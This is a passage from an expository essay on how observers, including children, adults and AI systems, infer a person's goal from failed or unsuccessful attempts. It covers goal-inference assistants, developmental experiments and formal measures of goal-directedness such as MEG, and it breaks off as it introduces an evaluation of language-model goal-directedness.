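*Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) also assumes a near-optimal planner, although it tracks goals with a particle filter derived from SIPS. People played a game in which they could either explore a map themselves or spend time watching another player who knew where to find a useful object. A model that inferred the other player's goal, and weighed what it could learn against the time spent watching, closely matched how long people watched. Most of the players they could watch were experts, and assuming that experts plan well does little harm.

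### Assistants that also listen

People often say something about what they want while they pursue it, and this can make up for uninformative behaviour. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant called CLIPS that uses both a person's words and their actions as evidence of their goal. CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for both itself and the person, and sometimes mentions part of it. A language model estimates how likely the person would be to say what they said given each possible goal and plan.

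In one problem, a player asks for a red key but needs two to reach the red gem. CLIPS infers the goal and picks up both keys. An assistant that followed the instruction literally would leave the player one key short, which is a small version of the same dead end.

In 30 such problems with four gems each, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 74%. Human raters gave it 67%. CLIPS gave it 55% when using only the words and 31%, little better than chance, when using only the actions. GPT-4V, a general model from 2023, gave it 29%.

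If an assistant treats its own inaction as part of the joint plan, and so as evidence of the person's goal, it will conclude that the person wants something that requires no help. CLIPS therefore infers the goal only from what the person does and says, and from how the situation changes.

Whether using up a key is a mistake depends on the rules, which people often learn from language. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write the rules of each puzzle as code, then ran an extension of SIPS on the result. In one maze, the player ignores some nearby keys and heads for another. If each key works only once, people think the player probably wants gem B, because someone who wanted gem A would have collected the nearby keys first. If people learn that keys are reusable, they consider A and B about equally likely. The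 system made the same adjustment. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, rated the gems about equally likely in the first case and B more likely in the second. Over five versions of the puzzle, the system's correlation with human ratings was between 0.74 and 0.79, while o3's ranged from 0.52 to 0.81. Newer models may well do better.

Language models can also supply the candidate goals or replace the planner. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) has a language model predict what a person would do under each goal and compares the predictions with what the person did. A language model's training text includes a great deal about the mistakes people make, so it might predict some that nobody thought to build into a planner. But its assumptions about people would be harder to check.

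Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, applied a particle filter to a robot arm that a person steers by hand. A language model keeps proposing new goals as the situation changes. For example, once the arm is holding a sponge, cleaning the plate becomes a likely goal and putting the sponge in the microwave an unlikely one. The robot weights each goal by how closely the person's movements match the help it would give for that goal. In a study with 12 people, the method reduced the time they spent steering.

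All these assistants have to decide when to act on a guess. In the detour, an assistant that acted too early would have helped the agent towards the yellow gem. *MindZero* (2026), which trains models to infer goals as events unfold, notes that helping with the wrong goal can cause serious problems, and that help is useless if it comes too late. The robot arm deals with this by returning full control to the person when their movements fit none of the proposed goals.

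An assistant can also ask the person. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) tested a kitchen robot that asks a question when it is uncertain enough to justify the interruption. In 967 simulated cooking sessions, it asked roughly two questions per session, and its best guess was right at over 75% of steps, up from 57.5%. However, the simulated cooks made no mistakes, and they leave imperfect cooks to future work.

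## How children and adults read failed attempts

Programs such as SIPS infer people's goals from their actions, which people do easily and begin to do before they can say much. Failed attempts help psychologists study this ability because they separate a person's goal from the result, as *Unwilling or unable?* (2023), a study of dogs, explains. When someone succeeds in opening a box, the goal and the result are the same, so a child who then opens the box could be responding to either.

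### Acts that nobody completed

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) used five toys that his laboratory had built, so no child could have seen them before. One was a dumbbell that came apart when someone pulled hard on both ends. Another was a box with a recessed button and a stick for pressing it. The other three were a loop to put over a prong, beads to put into a cylinder, and a square with a hole to fit over a post.

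Forty 18-month-olds took part, ten in each of four groups:

- Ten saw an adult complete each act three times.
- Ten saw the adult try three times and fail. His hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, for example, or the stick came down beside the button.
- Ten saw the adult handle the toys for just as long without attempting the act. He pushed the ends of the dumbbell inwards instead of pulling.
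- Ten saw no demonstration.

Each child then had 20 seconds with each toy. The children who had seen only failures completed 40 of their 50 acts, and those who had seen successes completed 38. The group that had seen the toys handled completed 10, and the group that had seen nothing completed 12. Children who had watched failures took about 5 seconds to complete an act, compared with 4 for those who had watched successes. Meltzoff saw no sign that the children who had watched failures were using trial and error. Eight of the ten children in that group completed the act with the first toy, so they hadn't needed several toys to learn what kind of game it was.

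The adult never made a face or said that he had failed, so the children had only his movements to go on. The stick missed to the left, then to the right, then too high, so the movements didn't lead step by step towards the goal. But the misses surround one target, and no other target is as close to all three. The misspellings "definotely", "defunitely" and "definitelu" surround "definitely" in the same way.

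We can put rough numbers on this. The box measured 16.5 by 15 cm and the button 3 by 2.2 cm. If the worst of the three misses landed 3 cm from the button's centre, and we grade a policy by its worst miss, three random touches of the box would do at least as well with probability 0.0015. That gives "press the button" a competence score of about 9.4 bits. It would have scored zero with an all-or-nothing utility. The rival goal "touch near the button but not on it" scores about 10.5 bits, but stating the exception probably takes more than the one extra bit it gains.

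The rival goal was correct here, because the adult was acting and meant to miss. He misled the children much as a chess hustler misleads a stranger.

### A machine that slips

Meltzoff then showed the dumbbell to 60 more children. Half saw a person's hand slip off the end. The other half saw a mechanical device with two pincers that gripped the dumbbell, pulled, and slipped off in much the same way. Of the children who watched the person, 60% pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who watched the machine. Both groups paid close attention, and neither seemed frightened.

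Meltzoff concludes that toddlers interpret people, but not objects, in terms of goals. But no group saw the machine succeed, so toddlers may just rarely copy machines. Children may also interpret some objects in terms of goals. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development* (2024), a review, describes studies in which infants from six and a half months could identify the goals of a humanoid robot.

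The difference makes sense if the observer judges policies rather than movements. The hand and the pincers moved in nearly the same way, but a person whose hand slips will probably grip harder next time, while a simple machine will probably repeat the same motion. An observer who expects this will give the person a higher score for "pull it apart" than the machine on the same evidence.

Meltzoff cautions that his experiments can't show whether toddlers think of an intention as something in the adult's mind or only see that people's actions have goals. Goal inference requires only the second.

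### Could the toys have given it away?

Children who saw no demonstration rarely put the loop over the prong, even though the shapes suggest it, so the toys alone weren't enough to prompt the action. But a failed attempt also brings the right parts together, and this might be the only hint a toddler needs.

Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) tested this in *Infants’ Behavioral Reenactment of “Failed Attempts”* with copies of Meltzoff's toys and two new conditions. In one, a screen hid the adult's act, so the child saw the toy only before and after it. In the other, the adult held the relevant parts still, about a centimetre apart, for ten seconds and then put them back. The dumbbell was already in one piece, so the adult just held it. The table shows the percentage of acts that children completed in each condition.

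| What the children saw | Meltzoff, 18 months | Huang and colleagues, 19 months | Huang and colleagues, 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful act | 76% | 76% | 70% |
| Failed attempts | 80% | 54% | 44% |
| Before and after, with the act hidden | – | 48% | 39% |
| Parts held close together | – | – | 48% |
| Unrelated handling | 20% | 25% | – |
| Nothing | 24% | – | – |

Failed attempts worked better than unrelated handling, as Meltzoff had found, but no better than either of the new conditions. Huang and colleagues also looked at what each child did first. Children who had seen the successful act began with it about 60% of the time, but those who had seen failed attempts did so only 32% of the time at 19 months and 24% at 17 months. They mostly did something else first, perhaps to explore the toy. Huang and colleagues suggest that the children were learning what the toys could do and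 need not have understood what the adult wanted.

An earlier replication produced results closer to Meltzoff's. According to Huang and colleagues, Bellagamba and Tomasello (1999) found that 18-month-olds completed 72% of the acts after seeing failed attempts, and fewer after seeing only the end result. Twelve-month-olds rarely completed an act they had only seen fail.

The challenge from Huang and colleagues is weaker than it looks. With ten children per group, their data on 19-month-olds are compatible with failed attempts being anything from about 20 percentage points less effective than the hidden act to about 30 points more effective. Children in the hidden-act condition had seen the loop on the prong, whereas those who saw failures had to work out that it belonged there, so similar rates needn't mean that both groups came to put it there in the same way. The condition with the parts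 held close together is harder to dismiss, but an adult who holds a loop in front of a prong for ten seconds may look as if they are about to put it on.

An observer can reasonably use the toys to infer the adult's goal. The toys make some goals more likely before the adult has done anything, much as word frequencies make some words more likely in spelling correction, and the adult's movements then add evidence. To show that children also use the movements, an experiment has to keep the objects the same and change what the adult is trying to do.

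### The same outcome by accident and on purpose

Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, did this with 24 infants aged 18 months. Each infant saw ten situations, five in which an adult had a problem and five in which much the same thing happened without being a problem for him. For each situation, the researchers could therefore compare 12 infants who saw the problem with 12 who saw the control. They describe four of the ten in detail:

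| Task | The adult has a problem | The adult has no problem |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | He drops a marker and can't reach it | He throws the marker on the floor |
| Cabinet | He bumps into the closed doors while trying to put magazines inside | He bumps into the doors while lifting magazines onto the top |
| Books | A book slips off the stack he is adding it to | He puts the book down beside the stack |
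| Flap | He drops a spoon through a hole in a box and can't get it out, not knowing about a flap in the side | He throws the spoon into the box |

In six of the ten tasks, infants did the helpful thing significantly more often when the adult had a problem than when he didn't. For example, they handed him a marker he had dropped but mostly left one he had thrown away. The other four tasks showed no significant difference. Twenty-two of the 24 infants helped at least once. They took an average of 5 seconds to help, and nobody rewarded or praised them.

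The controls rule out the idea that infants just like picking things up, tidying or opening doors. The marker ended up on the floor whether the adult dropped it or threw it, so the infants must have used something besides the outcome. They could see which he did and whether he then reached for it.

The adult also gave stronger hints over time. For the first ten seconds he looked only at the object, then he began to look at the infant as well, and after 20 seconds he named the problem ("My marker!"), but he never asked for help. The infants rarely needed eye contact, since 84% of the help came in the first ten seconds. He kept a neutral expression in the control trials, so his expression in the other trials may have helped the infants from the start.

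Warneken and Tomasello gave similar tasks to three young chimpanzees that humans had raised. In 13 trials each, the chimpanzees fetched an object the human was reaching for 5, 10 and 9 times, compared with 0, 3 and 0 times in 13 control trials where she didn't want it. They didn't reliably help with obstacles, wrong results or wrong methods, even in extra tasks that made the problem more obvious. The researchers suggest that an outstretched arm makes the goal easier to understand. In *Spontaneous altruism by chimpanzees* (2007), Warneken, Hare and colleagues found that chimpanzees living in semi-free conditions helped an unfamiliar human as much as infants did, with or without a reward. Chimpanzees are evidently willing to help, so those in the first study may have failed the other tasks because they didn't understand what the human was trying to do.

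Words can also show that an outcome was unwanted. *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)* describes a task, based on work by Carpenter and colleagues in 1998, in which an adult flaps the top of a box and says "Whoops!", then presses a button and says "There!" The box opens, and the adult asks the child to make it work. Children pass if they press the button and leave the top alone, which earlier studies found they could do at 12 months. The order of the actions is also a clue, because the adult presses the button last, just before the box opens.

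### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

Researchers can ask adults for their guesses while the action is still going on. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, did so to test an extension of the bounded planner from the key puzzle. Their agent can go wrong in three ways:

$$g_t \sim P(g_t \mid g_{t-1}, g_0), \qquad p_t \sim P(p_t \mid s_{t-1}, p_{t-1}, g_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim P(a_t \mid s_t, p_t)$$

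- **Goal.** The agent starts with the goal $g_0$. At each step, with probability $\varepsilon_g$, it confuses this goal with a similar one or, if it is already confused, returns to the original. In a spelling task, the similar goal is the same letters in a random order.
- **Plan.** The agent plans with the same limited, noisy search as before.
- **Action.** With probability $\varepsilon_a$, the agent does something at random instead of the action it had planned.

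The observer has to infer $g_0$, even while the agent is temporarily pursuing something else.

In the first experiment, 18 adults watched 16 runs of the key puzzle. Some runs were optimal. In others, the agent took a few false steps, went back for a key it had neglected, or locked itself out for good. The animation paused at certain points and participants chose the gem or gems they thought most likely, with higher pay for better guesses. In one run, the agent used a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem without collecting the other keys it needed. People picked red as soon as the door opened, although they knew that the agent would never get there. The full model also favoured red at that point. The Boltzmann model shifted probability from red to yellow, the only gem that the agent could still reach without a key.

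In the second experiment, 27 adults watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In one run it spelled "paer". People chose "pear" once all four letters were in place, and stayed confident when the agent later corrected the order. The Boltzmann model gave higher probability to words such as "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

Alanqary and colleagues compared the full model with the Boltzmann model and with versions that left out one kind of mistake. Overall, the full model's probabilities correlated most strongly with people's average judgements (0.87 in the maze and 0.86 in the spelling task). It fitted better than the others when the agent had locked itself out, gone back for a key, or misspelled the word. When the agent only took false steps in the maze, two models that allow only for wrong actions did slightly better. In the spelling task, other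 models did slightly better on both planning and action mistakes. The Boltzmann model did surprisingly well on the planning mistakes there, probably because the agent could undo them in a move or two, which made them look like slips.

The full model also had an advantage in the comparison because it had five adjustable settings in the spelling task, while the Boltzmann model had one. The researchers chose the settings that best matched the judgements they were trying to explain. They checked that the full model did better across most other settings too, so overfitting is probably not the main reason it fit better. Some of the fitted values are hard to take literally. The best $\varepsilon_g$ was 20% per step, the higher of only two values they tried. An agent with that setting would spend about half of a long run trying to spell the wrong thing, which people don't do when spelling a word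 like "pear".

Participants could often infer the goal without knowing what had gone wrong. After each of the last two runs, the researchers asked whether the agent had made a mistake. When it had, 81% noticed in the maze and 70% in the spelling task, and nobody reported a mistake when there was none. But participants identified action mistakes only 20% of the time. This is encouraging for the competence score, which doesn't diagnose mistakes either.

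### Trying again, correcting and frowning

Retrying and correcting errors are part of an agent's policy, like a typist's use of Backspace, so they affect the competence score. For the goal "have the marker", reaching for a dropped marker does better than leaving it, because the marker will sometimes land within reach.

Suppose someone gets the loop over the prong on one try in ten. If she would give up after a single try, her policy succeeds 10% of the time. If she would try up to 20 times, it succeeds 88% of the time, but she will still miss her first three tries 73% of the time. Three misses are therefore not unusual for someone with a good policy. But the score depends on the 88%, and a child who sees only those three misses has to guess that she would keep trying.

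When an agent stops is also evidence about its goal. Meltzoff's toddlers sometimes lost their own grip on the dumbbell, but they immediately pulled harder and stopped once it came apart. If they had wanted the feeling of their hands sliding off, they could have stopped much sooner. Likewise, the agent that spelled "paer" took its tower apart, even though the tower was already perfect for the goal "paer". Doing this makes sense if the goal is "pear" but not if it is "paer", so the correction is strong evidence against the contrived goal, although people had already guessed the real one. A missing correction, such as a typo left in a text, is weaker evidence, and an agent that has used up its only key can't correct anything.

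The score is less useful for interpreting a frown. Frowning doesn't help to get a loop over a prong, so a policy that frowns after each miss scores the same as one that doesn't. To use the frown as evidence, the observer needs a separate model of how people react when they don't get what they want, just as a spelling program needs a model of how people mistype. The exception is when the prior includes helpful bystanders, such as Warneken and Tomasello's infants. Looking upset or saying "My marker!" then makes success more likely, so it raises the score like any other useful action.

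### Testing AI models

The closest test of AI models to Meltzoff's is in *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026), which turns 46 kinds of psychological task into written multiple-choice questions, including 105 based on his failed-attempts experiment. The two people who checked each of those 105 questions gave the same answer 96% of the time. Across all 46 tasks, early models from 2023 got about half of the questions right, and the best models of late 2025 got more than 80%.

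Putting the task into words probably makes it easier, because a story has to describe the adult's movements, and a phrase like "tries to pull it apart" gives away the goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 also wrote most of the benchmark's questions, which people then checked, and this may have helped its score. The models did worst on questions about what another person can see, with a median accuracy of about 20%, no better than guessing among four options. An observer of a real attempt has to know what the person can see, because someone who doesn't know about the flap in the box will look for the spoon in the wrong place.

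Mimed actions are a harder test of reading movement because, like failed attempts, they never produce the real result. *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* (2025) examined the errors of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024. Against a blank background, its descriptions of the movement were only partly right in 54% of cases and completely wrong in 16%. A misleading background confused 24% of its answers. For example, it described a figure climbing in front of a concert hall as conducting an orchestra. Huang and colleagues suspected that toddlers, too, answer from the surroundings rather than from what the person does.

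In *How Well Can Vision-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?* (2025), Wen, Mainali and Sen showed four models 30 images and asked what the people in them intended. Smaller models sometimes named the right intention even though they had misread the picture. A test can detect this only if it includes pairs that differ only in the person's behaviour, like the dropped and the thrown marker.

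*Belief Without Behavior* (2026) comes nearer to such a test by controlling the signals that models receive from one another, although it doesn't involve failed actions. Most of the 16 vision-language models it evaluated didn't produce coherent nonverbal signals, and when signals were present, the models didn't act on them. One model behaved almost the same however the researchers changed its visual input, and another produced better signals without visual input than with it. Both are small, at 8 billion parameters, and the strongest current models may do much better. A system with a built-in structure for reasoning about other minds managed both parts of the task, so the task was possible.

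Language models can also fail to favour any goal when behaviour doesn't fit the rules. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) gave models part of a plan and asked them to rate the possible goals. In some problems, the recorded actions seemed impossible when they occurred, as can happen when earlier steps are missing from the record. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, guessed anyway in one of these problems. In another, it treated the goal as impossible to infer and rated every candidate equally, as plan recognition did in the dead-end maze.

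## Tasks so hard that most attempts fail

If a task is hard enough, even a person who does everything right will probably fail. Suppose someone has forgotten the code to a lock with 10,000 possible codes. She tries 50 different codes before she runs out of time, and none works. Her chance of success was one in 200, and nobody without the code could have done better in 50 tries, so her failure is no sign that she didn't want to open the lock.

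The competence score allows for this because it compares policies that face the same possible environments. A harder lock lowers every policy's chance of success but needn't change how the policies rank. With a million codes, her chance would fall to one in 20,000, and trying 50 different codes would still be better than trying 49.

This works only if the prior describes what she could have known. An observer who has since learned the code might use a prior that contains only that code. Under that prior, her 50 wrong tries have zero probability, so the score is zero.

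### What else she could have done

To calculate the score, the observer has to choose a baseline. One option is to compare her with random sequences of 50 codes. The only way to waste a try is to repeat a code, so a sequence does as well as hers if all its codes are different. The share of sequences that manage this is

$$\prod_{i=0}^{49}\left(1 - \frac{i}{10{,}000}\right) \approx 0.885$$

About 88% of the baseline does as well as she does, so the score for "open the lock" is only 0.18 bits, even though she has spent all her time trying to open it. Every policy in this baseline also spends all its time on the lock, so she gets credit only for not repeating herself.

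Now suppose that at each step she could have done any of ten things, such as reading, looking out of the window or entering a code. A policy that picks among these at random enters a code at all 50 steps with probability $10^{-50}$, so her score is about 166 bits. The evidence that she wanted to open the lock comes from the alternatives she gave up, so it depends on which alternatives the observer counts.

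| What the baseline policies do | Share that do as well | Score for "open the lock" |
|---|---|---|
| Enter a random code at every step | 88% | 0.18 bits |
| Choose one of ten activities at the start and stick to it | 8.8% | 3.5 bits |
| Choose between two activities at every step | about 1 in $10^{15}$ | 50 bits |
| Choose among ten activities at every step | about 1 in $10^{50}$ | 166 bits |
| Choose among a hundred activities at every step | about 1 in $10^{100}$ | 332 bits |

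People don't choose a new activity every few seconds, so 166 bits is probably too high. The 3.5 bits in the second row is probably too low, because she could have given up after ten failures and didn't. A score means little unless we know the baseline. Comparing two goals using the same baseline is safer, if the baseline includes policies that serve one goal much better than the other.

### She might just like turning the dial

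She might instead enjoy turning the dial and not care whether the lock opens. With ten activities to choose from at each step, "turn the dial as much as possible" scores 166.1 bits and "open the lock" scores 166.3. The 0.2-bit difference comes from her not repeating any codes, since she would have no reason to avoid repeats if she only liked turning the dial. This evidence grows roughly with the square of the number of tries and would reach 18 bits after 500 different codes. It isn't conclusive, though, because someone who enjoys turning the dial one notch at a time wouldn't repeat codes either.

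It would help more to know whether she would stop once the lock opened. Suppose it opens on the 51st try, and she has time for 20 more steps. If the observer grades only the actions they have seen, the scores are as follows.

| What she does after the lock opens | "Open the lock as soon as possible" | "Turn the dial as much as possible" |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the dial alone | 170 bits | 115 bits |
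| Keeps turning it | 170 bits | 236 bits |

Once the lock is open, her later actions don't affect the score for "open the lock". If she then leaves the dial alone, she has passed up 20 chances to turn it, and "open the lock" leads by about 55 bits. If she keeps turning it, the rival leads by about 66 bits.

The observer will rarely see this happen, since the lock stays shut in 199 out of 200 such attempts. The full competence score doesn't help much either, because it averages over all possible outcomes. Over 71 steps, a person who would stop when the lock opened misses only about a quarter of a turn on average, so her policy is still nearly perfect for the goal of turning the dial.

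An easier lock would let the observer tell the two goals apart. If it had only 20 codes, she would open it within 20 tries, and the observer could see whether she carried on afterwards. The observer could also tell her the code. If she wants the lock open, she'll enter it straight away.

### Guessing a password

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* contains a more extreme version of the lock, which Kosoy uses to show a problem in the theory of learning. An agent has to type a password of $n$ bits, one bit at a time. If the password is right, the agent reaches the only state that gives a reward and can stay there indefinitely; otherwise it starts again. The agent loses only time when it makes a mistake, whereas in the maze it used up its only key.

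An agent that tries every possibility in turn at ten keypresses a second needs about 12 days on average to find a 20-bit password and about 70,000 years to find a 40-bit one.

Learning theorists often judge an agent by its regret, which is how much less reward it gets than an agent that knew the environment from the start. Even a good learner can have large regret in an environment that has a short description and in which the agent can get quickly from one state to another. The password game is an example. Its description needs only about $n$ bits beyond the rules, and about $n$ keypresses are enough to reach any state, but even the best learner needs on the order of $2^n$ tries to find the password. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* uses the same game to show that learning time can grow far faster than description complexity.

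Kosoy concludes that the problem is with the standard rather than the learner, because the password is completely random and brute force is the only way to find it. She proposes separating an environment's structure, which a good agent should learn, from its random details, which the agent may have no way to work out.

One way to do this uses a quantity called sophistication. A near-shortest description of the environment can be split into a program and the program's input. The program holds the structure, and its minimum length is the sophistication. In the password game, the program would contain the rules and the input would contain the password. Kosoy hopes to prove, but has not yet proved, a guarantee under which an agent has to learn the rules quickly but isn't penalised in the same way for not knowing the password.

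The example also shows how little an observer can learn from results. After a thousand different guesses at a 20-bit password, even the best possible searcher has only about a 0.1% chance of having found it. Otherwise, it has received the same reward as an agent that never typed anything. An observer who watches how the agent searches can tell the two agents apart immediately.

Unlike regret, the competence score doesn't depend on how the observer represents uncertainty. Even the best policy has a lot of regret if we treat the unknown password as a million separate hypotheses, but it has none if we treat the same uncertainty as randomness within a single environment. The agent behaves the same way and earns the same average reward in both cases, and the score uses only that average.

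### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a different way to grade how well behaviour serves a goal. MEG measures how much better an observer can predict an agent's actions by assuming that the agent pursues the goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

An observer who wants to predict the agent's actions needs to know how good it is at pursuing the goal, so MEG considers every level of ability:

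1. For each expected utility that some policy can reach, find the most random policy that reaches it. "Most random" means having the highest entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability. This policy makes no assumptions about the agent beyond how well it does.
2. Use each of these policies to predict the agent's decisions, and take the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the agent did.
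3. Subtract the result for an observer who considers all actions equally likely.
4. Keep the highest value.

In symbols, where $\Pi_U$ is the set of policies from the first step,

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{D}\Big(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\Big)\Big]$$

The sum runs over the agent's decisions $D$. $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information the agent can base decision $D$ on, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options at $D$.

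For example, a mouse can go left or right, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model also gives that direction a probability of 80%. Its average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the MEG is 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has an MEG of 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

#### Calculating it

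MacDermott and colleagues show how to calculate MEG in Markov decision processes, which are tasks where the next situation depends only on the current one and the action taken. The most random policies then all have the form

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q_\beta(s,a)\big)$$

where $Q_\beta(s,a)$ is roughly the value of action $a$ in situation $s$ if the agent goes on acting with the same $\beta$. This is the Boltzmann model again, with $\beta$ fitted separately for each candidate goal. At $\beta = 0$ the model acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches perfect play.

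To find the best $\beta$, the observer starts with any value and compares the model's expected utility with the agent's. The observer raises $\beta$ if the agent's expected utility is higher and lowers it if the agent's is lower. The two expected utilities are equal at the best $\beta$. The formulas imply that MEG, like the competence score, depends on the agent's policy only through its expected utility.

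#### Do the two measures agree?

The competence score and MEG agree closely on the lock. If someone enters a new code at all 50 steps, with ten possible actions at each step, both are about 166 bits. If she enters codes at only 40 of the steps and does something else at the other ten, the competence score is 101 bits and MEG is about 98. If she enters a new code at all 50 steps but the only alternatives are other codes, both are 0.18 bits. The chess player who chose a top-three move 28 times out of 40 has a competence score of 62 bits and a MEG of about 60. In a long series of similar choices, the share of random sequences that do as well as the agent shrinks at the rate that MEG measures, so the two differ only by a small correction.

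The competence score and MEG can differ more when there are only a few decisions. In the mouse example, suppose the baseline consists of the four rules that fix a direction for each position of the cheese. Only one of these rules does at least as well as the mouse that goes the correct way 80% of the time, and it is also the only one that matches a perfect mouse. Both mice therefore have a competence score of 2 bits, although their MEG values differ.

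The measures also give different results for agents that work against a goal. A chess player who throws every game has a competence score of zero for winning but can get a high MEG for it, because MEG allows $\beta$ to be negative and assuming that she wants to lose predicts her moves very well. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such agents a negative value, and an observer inferring a goal would need to do so.

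#### Making the task easier

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind moves it one square further up than it intended. It gets 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 in a cliff square and loses 1 anywhere else.

In one experiment, they made the task easier by extending the goal to two, three and four squares, and measured an optimal agent each time. In the other, they kept the reward fixed and made the agent take some of its steps at random. They measured MEG for the true reward and for the reward that best explained the agent's behaviour, which they found with a small neural network.

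| Agent | MEG for the true reward (nats) | MEG for the fitted reward (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, 1 goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, 2 goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, 3 goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, 4 goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% of steps at random | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% of steps at random | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% of steps at random | 0.20 | 2.9 |

The agent was optimal in the first four rows, but MEG for the true reward mostly fell as the task got easier, with a small rise at the end. MacDermott and colleagues explain that when more policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. The competence score should behave similarly, because an easier task increases the share of the baseline that does as well as the agent.

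Shrinking the goal in CliffWorld makes the task harder in a different way from adding codes to the lock. It makes good policies rarer, which strengthens the evidence, while extra codes make success rarer for everybody and hardly change the evidence.

MEG for the fitted reward stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares. A reward for those squares alone explains its behaviour better than the true reward does, by 16.5 nats (24 bits) when there are four goal squares. Naming one square out of 40 takes only about 5 bits, so the net score might well also favour this narrower reward. The observer would have to block the nearest squares to find out whether the agent would accept the others.

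(With one goal square, the fitted reward does slightly worse than the true one. The fitting procedure can miss the best reward, so its results are lower limits.)

The results for random steps are more worrying for an observer of imperfect agents. An agent that took only a tenth of its steps at random had a MEG of 2.4 nats for the true reward. The score was probably this low because a random step beside a cliff loses so much reward that a much more random but more cautious agent could have earned as much. The fitted reward reached 26.1 nats, so an observer who chose the reward with the highest MEG would have chosen the wrong one. This kind of measure can therefore fail when a task punishes failed attempts, though not when success is just unlikely.

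The same could happen to the competence score. If each wrong code set off an alarm that the person at the lock badly wanted to avoid, policies that ignored the lock would do better than hers, and the score for her real goal could be close to zero.

#### What the observer chooses to measure

Like the competence score, MEG depends on the observer's choice of alternatives. MacDermott and colleagues warn that it can change if we describe a decision as having two options instead of many. They avoid contrived goals by defining utility over things other than the agent's own actions, such as the squares it visits, whereas the net score subtracts the goal's complexity. They also need to run different policies in the environment, so a recording of the agent's behaviour isn't enough.

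They prove a result about intermediate goals. Suppose the lock is on a safe, and the person's actions can affect whether she gets the money only by opening the lock. MEG for some goal about the lock will then be at least as high as for any goal about the money. An observer can therefore recognise that she is trying to open the safe without knowing what she wants from it.

By the same reasoning, if she chose all her codes in advance, some goal about the codes would explain her choices at least as well as "open the lock". The theorem no longer applies if her later choices depend on whether the lock has opened. In that case, someone who wants to open the lock also behaves differently from someone who enjoys turning the dial.

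### Hopeless tasks

A hard task becomes hopeless when nothing the agent does makes any difference. Suppose the lock has rusted solid and no code will open it. If the prior contains only rusted locks, every policy has the same expected utility, so the competence score is zero. MEG is also zero, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that this is true of MEG whenever an agent's decisions can't affect the utility in question.

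Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise MEG with several examples of this kind. In one, a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that contains none, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing the goal. In another, the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. They argue that a measure should distinguish having a goal from being able to reach it. They acknowledge that MEG is zero when there is no cheese, but point out that every behaviour gets the same zero, which is also the highest value available.

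This objection is correct if zero means "the mouse doesn't want cheese". MacDermott and colleagues instead read it as a lack of evidence, which they say doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. On that reading, zero is the right answer when the mouse knows that nothing it does can affect whether it gets cheese, because its movements then don't show whether it wants any.

But the mouse usually doesn't know this. If somebody presses a disconnected button at a pedestrian crossing ten times, everyone can see that they want to cross. The observer gets this right by using a prior in which the button might work, since pressing it is then better than not pressing it. Likewise, a mouse that thinks there may be cheese will search the grid systematically, which is good evidence that it wants cheese.

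If the observer thinks the rusted lock has even a 1% chance of working, the policies rank as they did before and the score goes back up to 166 bits. The score is still 166 bits if the chance is one in a billion, and it drops to zero only when the chance is exactly zero.

This jump shows a weakness of using ranks, because a policy gets full credit for a negligible advantage. Wearing a hat presumably makes a person very slightly more likely to survive a meteorite, so everyone in a hat scores slightly better for the goal "survive meteorites". MEG has the same weakness, since its value stays the same when the utility function is multiplied by any positive number.

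Psychologists sometimes use impossible tasks to measure motivation. In the anagram persistence test, people try to make words from sets of letters, and the psychologist records how long they keep trying. Some of the sets can't form any word, and the test works because the people taking it don't know which ones.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result only shows how well a formal model fits a system. The lock example partly supports this, since its score ranged from 0.18 to 332 bits depending on the baseline. But that doesn't make every model equally good. A baseline that assumes everyone is already entering codes is a poor choice for finding out whether somebody wants to open a lock.

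### Measuring failure against ability

Researchers testing AI models have tried to separate motivation from ability more directly. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) compare an agent's performance with the best it could have done using its own abilities:

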